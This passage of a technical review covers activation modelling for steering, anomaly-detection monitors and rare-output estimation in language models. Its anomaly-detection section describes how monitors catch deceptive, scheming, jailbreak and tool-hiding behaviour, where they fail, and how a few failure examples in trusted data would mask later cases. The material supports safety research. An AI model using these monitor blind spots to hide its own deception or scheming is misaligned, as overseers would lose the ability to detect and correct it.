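No further structure would be worth learning. Indirect evidence suggests that the trained networks do learn more than this. Luo and colleagues used single units inside the network to classify text on 113 yes-or-no questions. For the 8B model, the best unit had an average AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.82 for the language model's own neurons and 0.76 for sparse autoencoder features. Classifiers that used all the units scored 0.94, no better than classifiers that used the raw activation. The network therefore concentrates existing information in fewer units.

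Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, reached the same conclusion for ESM-2, a model that reads protein sequences. In the smallest version of ESM-2, the best single unit beat the best autoencoder feature on 104 of 110 biological concepts, but 20 autoencoder features together matched the unit on 94 of those 104.

### Repairing a steered activation

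Strong steering can push an activation so far from its usual range that the model writes repetitive or meaningless text. Luo and colleagues use the diffusion model to correct this:

1. Add the steering vector to the activation and standardise the result.
2. Mix it half and half with Gaussian noise.
3. Remove the noise with the network in 20 steps.
4. Undo the standardisation.

The noise hides small, unusual details, and the network replaces them with typical ones. More noise allows a larger correction but also destroys more of the original activation.

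With the repair, the model's text expressed the intended concept more strongly at the same fluency in three settings: steering with sparse autoencoder features, steering towards personality traits, and making text more positive or negative. In one positive-sentiment comparison at matched fluency, ordinary steering repeated "I was a very good student", while repaired steering produced text about a story that had always fascinated the narrator. The gains were largest when the steering vector was at least as long as an average activation. Some matched examples were still poor, such as a persona comparison with a fluency score of 34 out of 100.

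These are useful improvements, but the shape of the distribution may not cause them. If the network were the ideal linear network for Gaussian activations, steps 2 to 4 would multiply the steered activation plus noise by √(λ/(1 + λ)) along each principal axis. The factor is 0.995 for λ = 100, 0.71 for λ = 1 and 0.10 for λ = 0.01. A repair that uses only the covariance would therefore preserve the steering vector in directions where activations vary a lot and remove most of it where they hardly vary, which could by itself improve fluency.

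The linear repair, however, would leave a displacement of ten standard deviations along a high-variance axis almost unchanged, and no choice of λ makes it scale extreme values differently from ordinary ones. A nonlinear network could pull such a displacement back towards the range of real activations. Applying both repairs to the same steering vectors would show how much this difference matters.

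### The missing comparison with a single Gaussian

Luo and colleagues measured the quality of their samples with the Fréchet distance, which uses only the mean and covariance. For the 1B model, the distance from real activations was 0.53 for samples from the largest diffusion model and 1.99 for sparse autoencoder reconstructions of real activations. The distance between two sets of real activations was 0.22, which is roughly the lowest value that sampling error allows. For the 8B model, the corresponding distances were 5.93, 6.91 and 2.60.

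A Gaussian with the mean and covariance of the training activations would score about 0.22 on the 1B model, better than the diffusion model, so these figures can't show that the diffusion model improves on a Gaussian. Plots of the first two principal components don't help much either, because the autoencoder reconstructions also look nearly identical to real activations in them, despite their worse Fréchet distance.

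The effect on the language model's predictions is a better test. When Luo and colleagues replaced the 8B model's activations with the diffusion model's outputs, the language-modelling loss rose by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for autoencoder reconstructions. But the diffusion model started from real activations mixed half and half with noise, so most of the information along high-variance directions was still there. The result shows that the network removes noise well, but not how the language model would respond to activations generated from scratch. The linear repair would again be a natural baseline.

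The diffusion loss allows an even cheaper comparison. For any distribution, the best linear prediction has an average loss of

(π/2) × the average of √λ over all principal axes.

Along an axis with variance λ, the linear predictor's squared error is λ/((1 − t)²λ + t²), which averages to (π/2)√λ over t. A diffusion model with a lower loss than the linear predictor must have learned something that the covariance matrix doesn't contain. By the curve that Luo and colleagues fitted to their training runs, the loss of their largest network for the 1B model should be about 0.76. The linear predictor's loss is 1.08 if the variance along the k-th axis is proportional to 1/k, which would make the network clearly better, but only 0.51 if the variance is proportional to 1/k^1.5. Whether the network beats the linear predictor therefore depends on the eigenvalues of the standardised activations' covariance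 matrix, which are easy to compute but which the paper doesn't report.

For the mixture, comparing likelihoods would be simpler, because both it and a Gaussian have an explicit density. Researchers would fit a full-covariance Gaussian and a mixture to the same activations, then average each model's log p(x) over activations from new documents. Massive activations would need separate treatment, since a few of them could dominate the average. The mixture wouldn't necessarily score higher. It can represent separate clusters, but it models correlations within each region along only ten directions, while a full covariance matrix models them along all 4,096. Shafran and colleagues trained their mixtures by maximising likelihood but didn't report this comparison.

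*The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* (2026) made a comparison of this kind for a related quantity, the change in an activation from one layer of Pythia-160M to the next. Its richest model predicts the change from the current activation, with an average and covariance that vary from place to place. Over the first five transitions, its log-likelihood on new data was 5.0 to 10.6 nats higher than that of a Gaussian that ignores the current activation. (A nat is a factor of e, about 2.7, in probability density.)

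The fairer Gaussian baseline is a linear prediction with one fixed error covariance, which is what a joint Gaussian over the activation and its change implies. Against this baseline, the advantage shrank to between 1.2 and 6.2 nats. The remaining advantage is still evidence of non-Gaussian structure, but in most transitions more than half of the apparent advantage came from a Gaussian baseline that was too weak.

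Likelihood alone can't show whether a density model's samples are suitable for interventions, because the model can get most of its score from details that don't affect later layers. The samples should also be put through the plateau, growth and barrier tests that Gaussian samples failed in the previous section. There are no published results from these tests for either the mixture or the diffusion model.

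### Does a repaired activation stay realistic?

Hinjos and Urcelay tested repair over a longer process. They steered three properties of proteins, including electric charge, by changing activations in ESM-2 and resampling a tenth of the amino acids in each of 30 rounds. Repair made the steering much more effective and returned individual steered activations to normal levels of diffusion loss. But when they fed the finished proteins back into ESM-2, the activations for proteins from repaired runs were no more typical than those for proteins from unrepaired runs. The proteins from repaired runs were also no more likely to fold.

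The same diffusion model repaired the activations and scored how typical they were, so a good score is weak evidence that an individual activation is realistic. The result for finished proteins is more informative because it includes the effects of everything that happened after the intervention. Hinjos and Urcelay attribute the problem to the amount of rewriting and the method for choosing new amino acids, and found that the final fold quality was about the same regardless of the starting protein. Language models write one token after another and don't usually rewrite a tenth of their text 30 times, so they may not have this problem, but a realistic activation at one layer still doesn't guarantee a realistic final output.

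### Unreachable and improbable activations

Some researchers describe steered activations as "off the manifold", meaning outside the region that real activations occupy. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under fairly general assumptions, the probability that any text prompt could produce exactly the same activation as steering is zero. This sounds similar to saying that steered activations are off the manifold, but it is a quite different claim.

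The theorem relies on the fact that a model has a finite vocabulary, so its prompts form a countable set, and so do the activations they produce. The space of possible activations is continuous, so the reachable activations are isolated points or, at most, a set with no volume. Mishra and colleagues call everything else a hole. A random steering vector added to one reachable activation would land on another only if it exactly matched the difference between them.

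Steering vectors in practice are not random, since researchers usually compute them from the model's own activations. The proof handles this in three steps:

- For a fixed steered prompt and a fixed candidate prompt, the squared distance between their activations is a smooth function of the model's weights. More precisely, it is real-analytic if the model uses nonlinearities such as GELU.
- A real-analytic function that isn't zero everywhere is zero only on a set with no volume. It is therefore enough to find one setting of the weights for which the two activations differ.
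- Random initial weights almost surely avoid the exceptional set, and a finite number of ordinary training steps preserves this.

For difference-of-means vectors, the theorem requires at least two prompts in each class. With only one in each, adding the difference to the second prompt's activation would give exactly the first prompt's activation. In another version of the theorem, the vector is designed to produce such a match at one token, and the steered and unsteered activations then almost surely differ at the next token.

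Steered activations can be unreachable without being improbable or unusual. If we add a tiny random number to each coordinate of a real activation, the result is almost surely unreachable, but later layers will process it almost exactly like the original. Samples from a Gaussian, a mixture or a diffusion model are almost surely unreachable too, however realistic they are. The theorem would apply even to a perfect model of a smooth activation distribution, so we can't use it to choose between interventions.

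An activation can also be reachable but improbable. For example, a prompt of random characters produces a reachable activation that ordinary text might never come near. The activations of the finished proteins in the previous experiment were also reachable, since they came from actual sequences, but they were atypical. Realism depends on how close an intervention comes to common activations and on how later layers respond. Mishra and colleagues leave closeness to future work.

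They also tried to recover prompts from activations in three small models with up to 1 billion parameters. Their algorithm finds the prompt one token at a time by comparing the target with the activation for every token in the vocabulary. It recovered every prompt from unsteered activations, but with steered activations it never found a match for the first token. When they forced it to choose the nearest token each time, it usually returned the original prompt. Steering had moved the activations noticeably, but not closer to those of another prompt of the same length.

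The theorem assumes exact arithmetic. Real models store activations with limited precision, so only finitely many values are possible and exact matches could occur. In a model with 4-bit weights, steered activations still had no match, but the proof doesn't cover this case.

### Good text without a model of the distribution

An intervention can also work well without modeling real activations. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) trains a network that takes only a short description of a concept and changes the model's activations so that the model writes about it. The network moves an activation in three steps and recalculates the direction at each step, much like the diffusion model does. But it learns by predicting the words of example texts about the concept, and its loss does not reward typical activations.

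Jin and colleagues compared methods on AxBench, a standard steering benchmark that combines scores for concept, instruction following and fluency on a scale from 0 to 2. "New concepts" are ones that the network didn't see in training:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, training concepts | Gemma-2-2B, new concepts | Gemma-2-9B, new concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-step flow | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.113 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.091 |
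| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | – | – |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | – | – |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.151 | – | – |

The per-coordinate affine maps described earlier scored 0.144 on the training concepts when they acted at the same layer. The flow's text also stayed fluent over a wide range of steering strengths, whereas text from the other steering methods deteriorated. But the flow had far more parameters and training data, with 98 million trainable parameters and about 16,000 concepts, so the results are weak evidence about Gaussian methods themselves. They do show that fluent text is a poor sign of realistic activations, because a network trained on text can find unusual activations that later layers happen to handle well.

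Jin and colleagues interpret their network's paths as evidence about the geometry of activation space. The early and later steps point in different directions, with a cosine below 0.25, and different tokens move in different directions. A one-step version scored 0.837 on new concepts, compared with 1.015 for three steps. But three steps also require three passes through the network, so some of the gain may come from extra computation. The curved paths could also be specific to this network rather than necessary for good steering.

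*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) offers more direct support for following a curve. It studies how a language model represents its estimate of a distribution of numbers, and finds that the activations for different means lie along a curve. Moving in a straight line between two average activations pushed the model's predictions far from any distribution with the right spread, while moving along a curve fitted to the activations kept them much closer. Because the target is known, the experiment can check the whole output distribution, which is a stricter test than asking a judge whether the text is fluent.

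## Does distance from a fitted Gaussian identify anomalous activations?

A fitted Gaussian can also help decide whether a real activation is unusual. Given enough activations from trusted inputs, a developer can fit a Gaussian to them, measure how far each new activation lies from it, and flag the most distant ones. This method needs no examples of failures, whereas a probe can only learn to recognise failures that someone has already collected.

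### Building a detector

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on trusted inputs and record one activation from each, often at the last token.
2. Estimate the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ.
3. Regularise Σ so that it has a stable inverse.
4. Score each new activation by its Mahalanobis distance M from μ.
5. Flag the input if the score exceeds a threshold.

The third step matters most when there are fewer trusted inputs than coordinates, because Σ then has no inverse. One solution is to add a small constant ε to every diagonal entry of Σ. Any direction in which the trusted activations never vary then has variance ε, so a tiny deviation along it can dominate the score. One detector in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) instead uses only the directions in which the trusted activations vary. This avoids the problem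 but ignores deviations in all other directions, where a new kind of behaviour might appear.

Researchers often repeat the procedure at several layers. They can average the scores or use logistic regression to weight the layers, although fitting the regression normally requires some anomalous examples.

### A ranking, a threshold or a likelihood

Whether the detector needs Gaussian activations depends on how its score is used. A reviewer who only wants to read the hundred strangest conversations needs a good ranking, which is also all that AUROC measures. Mahalanobis distance can rank activations sensibly even if they aren't Gaussian. In a scale mixture, for example, the density still falls steadily with distance from the mean.

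Even when activations are exactly Gaussian, ranking them by distance misses anomalies near the layer's mean. The mean itself scores 0, the most normal score possible, although practically no activation lies near it. A detector that also flagged unusually small distances would fix this. Another option is to score how typical an activation is by a diffusion model's loss, as the protein study in the previous section did.

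An automatic detector also needs a threshold. For Gaussian activations, M² follows a chi-squared distribution, so in 768 dimensions only 0.1% of ordinary activations exceed 895. But suppose 2% of ordinary activations lie 1.2 times as far from the mean as the rest. Their M² averages about 1,106 with a standard deviation of 56, so nearly all of them exceed 895. The detector then flags about 2% of ordinary inputs, twenty times the intended rate. Heavy tails in separate coordinates raise the rate less than this shared variation in length does. If the whitened coordinates were independent with logistic tails, the rate would be about 0.8%.

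Error in estimating Σ also causes false alarms, even if the activations are exactly Gaussian. When Σ is estimated from n trusted activations, M² for a new activation averages about dn/(n − d) instead of d. For d = 768 and n = 10,000, this average is 832, and about 8% of ordinary activations exceed the threshold of 895.

Held-out data solves both problems. The developer scores trusted inputs that were not used in the fit and sets the threshold at a high percentile of their scores, such as the 99.9th. If a new ordinary input comes from the same distribution as the held-out inputs, the chance that it scores higher than all n of them is 1/(n + 1), whatever the shape of the distribution. So 999 held-out inputs are enough for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

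The shape of the distribution still affects how many anomalies the detector catches. In the example with 2% of activations further out, the correct threshold for M² is about 1,200, so the detector misses anomalies with M² between 895 and 1,200 that it would have caught if the activations had been Gaussian.

Some uses, such as estimating the probability that an input is anomalous, need an actual likelihood. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best detector ranks inputs by their density among anomalies divided by their density among ordinary inputs. Mahalanobis distance gives this ranking if ordinary activations are Gaussian and anomalies follow a Gaussian with the same mean and the same covariance multiplied by a constant greater than one. Claiming that the distance is optimal therefore also requires an assumption about the distribution of anomalies, which is usually unknown.

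### Distances from classes and from a background

A single Gaussian describes trusted data poorly when the data fall into clusters. For image classifiers, *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) gave each class its own mean but used one covariance matrix for all classes. Its score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean.

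Their theoretical reason for expecting the activations in each class to be Gaussian is weak. If the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance, the probability of each class given the activation has the same form as the output of a standard softmax classifier. They suggest that the activations of a trained softmax classifier might therefore be Gaussian within each class. But the same form arises whenever the density of activations in class c is h(x) · exp(w_cᵀx + b_c), where h can be almost any function that the classes share, so the classes need not be Gaussian.

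The detector worked well anyway. Lee and colleagues tested it on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as the anomalies, and set the threshold to accept 95% of ordinary images. Using the classifier's confidence detected 32% of the anomalies, while using the distance at one layer detected 55%. Combining layers raised this to 91%, and also shifting each image slightly towards the nearest class before scoring raised it to 96%.

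Anomalies that closely resemble the trusted data are harder to catch. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) proposes the relative Mahalanobis distance for these cases. It fits a second Gaussian to all the classes together and subtracts the squared distance from this background:

relative score = min over classes c of [M_c(x)² − M₀(x)²].

The subtraction helps because most directions don't distinguish the classes. With C classes, the class means differ in at most C − 1 directions. In the remaining directions, after whitening, the class Gaussian and the background Gaussian are the same, so their contributions cancel exactly. For 100 classes in 768 dimensions, at most 99 directions affect the score. This removes a lot of noise, and the paper reports gains of up to 15% in AUROC on a genomics task. But the score can't detect an anomaly that appears only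 in the other 669 directions.

### Rejecting harmful requests

Anthropic tested the method on a language assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The trusted data were ordinary requests for help, and the anomalies were prompts written to provoke harmful answers. Since requests for help don't fall into natural classes, the paper used a simplified relative distance, which is the squared distance from the fitted Gaussian minus the squared distance computed from the variances alone.

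This score measures how much an activation departs from the usual correlations. In the earlier example of two coordinates with a correlation of 0.8, the point (2, 0) has a full squared distance of 11.1 and a variances-only distance of 4, so its score is 7.1. At (2, 2), where the coordinates are high together as usual, the score is 4.4 − 8 = −3.6. The subtraction should make the score less sensitive to an activation's length, because both squared distances average d on the trusted data. Stretching every activation by the same factor increases both averages equally, so the average difference stays at zero.

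The simplified relative distance beat the plain distance at every layer and model size in Anthropic's experiments. Its best AUROC was about 0.85, in the middle layers of a 52-billion-parameter model. Training a linear classifier with just ten harmful prompts added raised the AUROC to 0.94. With the same ten prompts, a 13-million-parameter model reached 0.86, slightly better than the distance achieved on the 52-billion-parameter model.

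### Mechanistic anomaly detection

One aim of anomaly detection is to flag unusual inputs, such as harmful requests. A more ambitious aim is to notice when a model produces an ordinary-looking output for an unusual reason. Paul Christiano described this problem in the Alignment Research Center's 2022 *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge").

His example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault that contains a diamond. In the trusted data, whenever the model predicts that the cameras will keep showing a diamond, it does so because the diamond really stays in the vault. On a new input, the model might make the same prediction because a thief will replace the diamond with a fake. The predicted images are the same, but the explanation for the trusted cases no longer applies.

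ARC distinguishes this from ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for strange inputs. A model could process a strange input normally, or an ordinary one abnormally. ARC hoped a good method would catch a model that behaves honestly in training but deceives people later, because a different mechanism would then produce its answers. It planned to find formal explanations of the model's behaviour and test whether they still applied.

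A Gaussian fitted to activations is a much cruder substitute. It can detect a new mechanism only if the mechanism moves the activations away from the trusted ones, and it also responds to activations that are new for any other reason.

### Models that answer differently for Bob

Mallen and Belrose (2023) built a test for such detectors in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions. The models answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" but follow a faulty rule when it contains "Bob", such as accepting a sum only if its first digit is one too high. The faulty rule sometimes gives the correct answer, and in those cases the answer alone doesn't reveal whether the model followed it.

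Mallen and Belrose trained the detector only on Alice's easy questions. A linear probe at each layer outputs one number, and they fitted a Gaussian to the vectors of these outputs to compute the Mahalanobis distance. They then tested whether the distance could distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. With logistic regression probes, the AUROC averaged 0.94. It was nearly 1 on all five arithmetic tasks but only 0.78 on science questions.

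With this design, the detector could succeed just by recognizing that the name isn't "Alice". Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names for each character. They trained the detector on four of the Alice-like names and tested it on twelve new names. They tried many detectors on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and none worked across all models and tasks.

Anomalies were usually easy to detect in arithmetic, with average AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.97 across detectors. But on questions about city populations, the average was 0.91 for Mistral and 0.49 for Llama, which is no better than chance. Llama did answer these questions differently for Bob, so its low score isn't simply due to a failure to create the behaviour. The same was true of a review-sentiment task, where the average was 0.53.

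Mallen and Belrose also mention a problem that AUROC does not measure. They fit their detector on easy questions, but it has to accept Alice's hard ones as normal. If hard questions shift the activations, a threshold set on held-out easy questions will produce too many false alarms, even if the activations are perfectly Gaussian. This shift can be large. EleutherAI, the research group behind both studies, plotted Mistral's activations for the population questions and found that, in the middle of the network, those for Alice's hard questions were well separated from those for her easy ones.

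### Is the Gaussian shape the bottleneck?

If the detectors failed because activations aren't Gaussian, more flexible descriptions of the trusted data should do much better. Johnston and colleagues tested several, with these average AUROCs:

| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor on activations | 0.846 | 0.762 |
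| Mahalanobis distance on flow outputs | – | 0.737 |
| Density according to the flow | – | 0.581 |
| Number of new autoencoder features | – | 0.737 |
| Autoencoder features, variances only | – | 0.729 |

The local outlier factor compares the density of points around an activation with the density around its nearest neighbours, so it does not assume that the distribution has a particular overall shape. It improved on Mahalanobis distance by only two or three points. Another detector counts the sparse autoencoder features that are active on a new input but never on a trusted one. It did about as well as Mahalanobis distance, and the two detectors' AUROCs had a correlation of 0.99 across tasks and layers.

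A normalising flow is a neural network that learns an invertible map from a complicated distribution to a simple one, and so provides an explicit density. The flow's density was a poor anomaly score, but EleutherAI had trained the flow on activations from the original Llama model, not on the trusted activations of the fine-tuned one. Its density may therefore have been low for all the quiz questions, whether Alice or Bob was answering, so this was not a fair test of whether a better density helps. A flow trained on the trusted activations might do better.

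Mahalanobis distance on the flow's outputs closely matched the distance on raw activations on every task, which EleutherAI found somewhat surprising. This may be because the flow is nearly linear over the narrow range of activations that quiz questions produce. Invertible linear maps don't change Mahalanobis distance, so a nearly linear flow should hardly change the scores.

The distance between the two kinds of activation did predict how well detectors worked. EleutherAI measured this separation as the squared distance between the average Alice and Bob activations, divided by the total variance. Johnston and colleagues report that no detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01 and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama had less separation than Mistral, which fits Llama's lower scores.

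In high dimensions, a small shift is hard to detect by distance even if all the activations are Gaussian. Suppose the activations have 4,096 coordinates and an anomaly shifts them by 1.8 standard deviations in one direction. A linear probe along that direction would have an AUROC of 0.9. But the shift adds only 1.8², or about 3.2, to the average squared distance M², and M² has a standard deviation of 91 among ordinary activations. The distance therefore has an AUROC of 0.51. The shift would have to be about 13 standard deviations for the distance to reach an AUROC of 0.9.

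This is probably a bigger limitation than the shape of the distribution. It would explain why ten harmful prompts helped Anthropic's detector so much, since even a few examples show roughly where to look. Mallen and Belrose's detector may also have benefited from using only one number per layer. In a 32-layer model, a shift of about 4 standard deviations in those numbers would be enough for an AUROC of 0.9.

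Unlabelled data can help in a similar way. In EleutherAI's first experiments with many names, Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.87 on Mistral, while quantum entropy, which also uses the unlabelled test activations, averaged 0.94. Quantum entropy whitens these activations with the trusted covariance matrix, finds the direction in which their variance is largest, and gives that direction extra weight. The method uses only means and covariances, so the improvement didn't come from a better model of the distribution's shape. But it requires many anomalies of the same kind, and the developer can't use it to catch the first one as it happens.

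On Llama, quantum entropy averaged only 0.79. EleutherAI called its overall results discouraging and made this line of work a lower priority.

### When lengths vary too much

Image classifiers provide the best evidence that the shape can matter. The class-based distance works well for some networks and badly for others with similar accuracy. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, traced much of this difference to the lengths of the activation vectors in the layer before the output.

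In SwinV2-B, one of the problem networks, activation lengths varied far more within and between classes than in samples from the fitted Gaussians. The activations also had much heavier tails than a normal distribution along the individual directions plotted. Short activations had small distances from the fitted Gaussians whether the image was ordinary or anomalous. This explains some of the detector's odd failures. For example, it accepts a plain black image because an image with so little variation produces short activations.

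The remedy in *Mahalanobis++* is to divide every activation by its length before estimating the means and covariance, and to do the same to each new activation. This moved the plotted distributions closer to normal and made the classes' covariances more alike. Müller and Hein tested it on 44 networks, with thresholds that accept 95% of ordinary images. The table shows the percentage of anomalous images that the detector wrongly accepted, averaged over five datasets:

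| Network | Plain distance | After dividing by length |
|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 41.6 | 26.7 |
| DeiT3-B16 | 39.8 | 32.5 |
| ViT-B16 (augreg) | 25.7 | 28.3 |
| ViT-L16 (augreg) | 21.0 | 23.9 |
| Average of all 44 | 42.5 | 34.9 |

Only three networks got worse, including the two labelled "augreg" after their training recipe. The lengths of their activations already behaved roughly as a Gaussian predicts, and the plain distance already worked well on them. This supports the explanation. But dividing by length changes several things at once, so the result doesn't show whether heavy tails or unequal covariances did more harm. The relative distance hardly helped on average, wrongly accepting 41.8% of anomalies, or 38.9% when combined with division by length.

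Dividing activations by their length might help less in language models. Many of them already divide activations by their root-mean-square value before each block, so a detector applied after that step gets much of the effect. The division could still help in the residual stream, but it would also hide any anomaly that changes only an activation's length.

### A 2026 test on unfamiliar failures

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested the distance as an addition to a guard model, a classifier that labels conversations safe or unsafe. They trained guard models from Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, two families of open models from 2024, on data that excluded seven kinds of failure. They then fitted a Gaussian to each guard model's final-layer activations on safe training conversations.

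The combined score is the guard's score plus λ times the distance. To choose λ, they took the largest value that didn't reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations. They set the threshold so that 1% of held-out safe conversations exceeded it. Nothing in this procedure requires a Gaussian shape. For Gemma 2 9B, the table shows the percentage of unsafe conversations that each version caught:

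| Failure | Guard model | Guard plus distance |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 64.7 |
| Lying about failed or missing tools | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8 | 8.5 |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 47.7 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 53.8 |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7 | 87.8 |

Adding the distance raised the paper's headline average from 38.8% to 44.8%, but that average includes familiar unsafe conversations. Over the seven unfamiliar failures alone, the average rose from 31.3% to 38.1%. Adding the distance also raised the average in the other five models, by 2.6 to 7.6 percentage points, so the benefit is fairly dependable. But it is small where it matters most, since the combined monitor still misses over 90% of the failures that involve tools or code.

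The choice of activations had a large effect. The headline figure of 44.8% came from the guard model's last-token activations. With last-token activations from the original Gemma model, the figure was 39.4%, barely better than the guard alone. Fine-tuning the guard had presumably made safety-relevant differences larger relative to other differences, which is necessary for the distance to work in a high-dimensional space.

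### Unusual is not the same as harmful

The main objection to these detectors is that they measure how unusual an activation is, while developers want to know whether the model is being harmful or dishonest. Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, which the training data didn't include. The guard alone flagged none of them, but it flagged 98.4% when the distance was added.

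They reply that developers can add harmless but unusual conversations to the trusted data. Including just 20 Swahili conversations in the Gaussian fit reduced the false-alarm rate on Swahili to 7.6% without changing the detection of unsafe conversations.

Twenty examples among tens of thousands can make such a difference because they change the covariance matrix. If m of the n trusted activations share a shift in one direction, they add variance along that direction. That shift, whatever its size, can then add no more than about n/m to the M² of a new activation. With n = 40,000 and m = 20, the limit is 2,000.

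By the same arithmetic, if the trusted data includes 20 examples of an undetected failure, they will hide later cases just as effectively. A developer therefore has to check flagged conversations carefully before adding them to the trusted set.

Another reply is that a flag can send the conversation for closer review instead of blocking it. This becomes less practical the rarer unsafe conversations are. If one conversation in 10,000 is unsafe, and a monitor catches 38% of those and flags 1% of the rest, only about one flag in 260 is correct. An automated reviewer might be able to check that many false flags, but a human team could not if there were millions of conversations a day.

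A lower threshold or cleaner trusted data wouldn't help detect failures whose activations look ordinary. When Llama answered Bob's population questions using the wrong rule, its activations were too similar to the trusted ones for any of the detectors to work well.

Detectors might work better if they measured something closer to the reasons for an output. Johnston and colleagues also fitted detectors to estimates of how much the model's answer would change if each attention head's output were replaced by its average. These detectors did worse overall than those fitted to raw activations, but the two kinds succeeded and failed in somewhat different cases, with a correlation of 0.60. In several cases where activation-based detectors were no better than chance, the detectors based on attention heads did modestly better. Simply combining the two kinds of feature didn't improve average performance.

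## Can a Gaussian fit estimate the probability of outputs too rare to sample?

An anomaly detector checks inputs as they arrive, but a developer may want to know before release how often a model will do something it should never do. Running the model on random inputs gives a useful estimate only if the behaviour occurs during testing. If it occurs once in a billion inputs, a million test runs will almost certainly miss it, but a model that handles a billion requests a day will do it about once a day.

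Wu and Hilton (2024) described this problem for ARC in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, calling it low probability estimation. They studied small language models that give every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and always output the token with the highest logit. The task is to estimate how often a model outputs a chosen target token on random inputs, when that output is so rare that it would probably never occur in a sample of practical size.

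Some of their methods, which they call activation extrapolation, fit a distribution to the activations or logits in a sample, then calculate the probability under that distribution that the target has the highest logit. This probability depends on the far tail of the distribution, which the mean and covariance don't determine.

### Fitting a normal curve to the logit gap

The simplest method, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), takes the target token's logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens for each input. This difference is positive only when the target has the highest logit. GLD computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the differences over the sample, then estimates the probability that the target has the highest logit as the probability that a normal variable with parameters μ and σ exceeds zero.

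GLD assumes that only this gap, not the whole activation, is normally distributed, but the assumption has to hold far beyond any value in the sample. Suppose the gap has mean −20 and standard deviation 4. The model outputs the target when the gap reaches zero, which is five standard deviations above the mean. This happens about 3 times in 10 million if the gap is normal. It happens about once in 10,000, or 400 times as often, if the gap follows a logistic distribution, which often fits pooled residual-stream values better. With a mean of −40 and the same standard deviation, the two probabilities differ by a factor of about 10¹⁵.

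A larger sample wouldn't help much unless it was large enough to contain wins. If the gap is normally distributed, sampling error in μ and σ with 65,536 inputs typically changes the first estimate by less than 10%.

The gap wouldn't be exactly normal even if the logits were jointly Gaussian, because the highest of several Gaussian logits isn't normal. Suppose the target has two rivals, and its gaps from them are independent standard normals. Both gaps exceed 3 with a probability of about 1.8 in a million, but a normal curve fitted to the smaller gap gives 7.9 in a million.

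In their experiments, Wu and Hilton replaced the normal tail with a more flexible formula,

exp(−(aμ/(σ + ε))² + b) + c,

and chose the four constants a, b, c and ε to match the known probabilities of a set of target tokens. This can correct a tail that is too thin by a similar amount for every token. It still assumes that μ and σ are enough to predict how rare a token is.

### Recombining parts of real activations

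Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses the whole activation just before the matrix multiplication that produces the logits:

1. Record the activations for n random inputs and whiten them.
2. Find the shortest whitened vector that makes the target win. If activations were Gaussian, this would be the most probable activation that produces the target.
3. Split each activation into a part a along that direction and a remainder b.
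4. Combine every a with every b, and report the share of the n² combinations in which the target wins.

With 65,536 activations, this gives 4.3 billion combinations. For any given b, the values of a that produce the target output form a single interval, so the method can sort the a's once and look up how many fall in each interval instead of checking every combination.

QLD assumes that a and b are independent, but not that either is Gaussian. It uses their observed values, so it preserves heavy tails along the chosen direction and clusters in the remainder. Whitening only makes a and b uncorrelated, which implies independence if the activations are jointly Gaussian.

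QLD can fail badly on the earlier scale mixture, in which one vector in ten is three times its usual length. Let r be the root-mean-square entry of b, which is about 1 for ordinary vectors and 3 for enlarged ones. Suppose a longer remainder raises the other tokens' logits, so that the target has the highest logit only if a exceeds 2 + 3r. Vectors from this mixture meet that condition about 1.3 times in 100,000. But QLD pairs an enlarged a with an ordinary b in 9% of its combinations, and 4.8% of those meet the condition. Its estimate is about 0.43%, more than 300 times too high. Language models normalise raw lengths just before this point, which limits this kind of dependence between a and b, but lengths can still vary after whitening.

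QLD also saves samples only if the event depends on both a and b. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with an example in which a and b are independent and normally distributed. For an event with probability one in a billion, QLD needs about 32,000 samples if the event depends equally on a and b, 100,000 if b counts twice as much as a, and a billion if the event depends only on a.

### How the methods compared in 2024

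Wu and Hilton tested transformers with one, two and four layers, each with 512 coordinates and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. They used eight input distributions, including hexadecimal characters, Python code and Spanish text, and drew every token in an input independently. For most combinations of model and distribution, they picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They measured the true probabilities by running 4.3 billion inputs, but allowed each method only about 65,536.

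They also tested two importance sampling methods. These draw inputs from a different distribution, under which the model outputs the target more often. To correct for this, both methods weight each occurrence of the target by how much less likely its input was under the original distribution. One method adjusts the probabilities at each token position separately. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can find combinations of tokens that together produce the target.

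The score for an estimate q of a true probability p is the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

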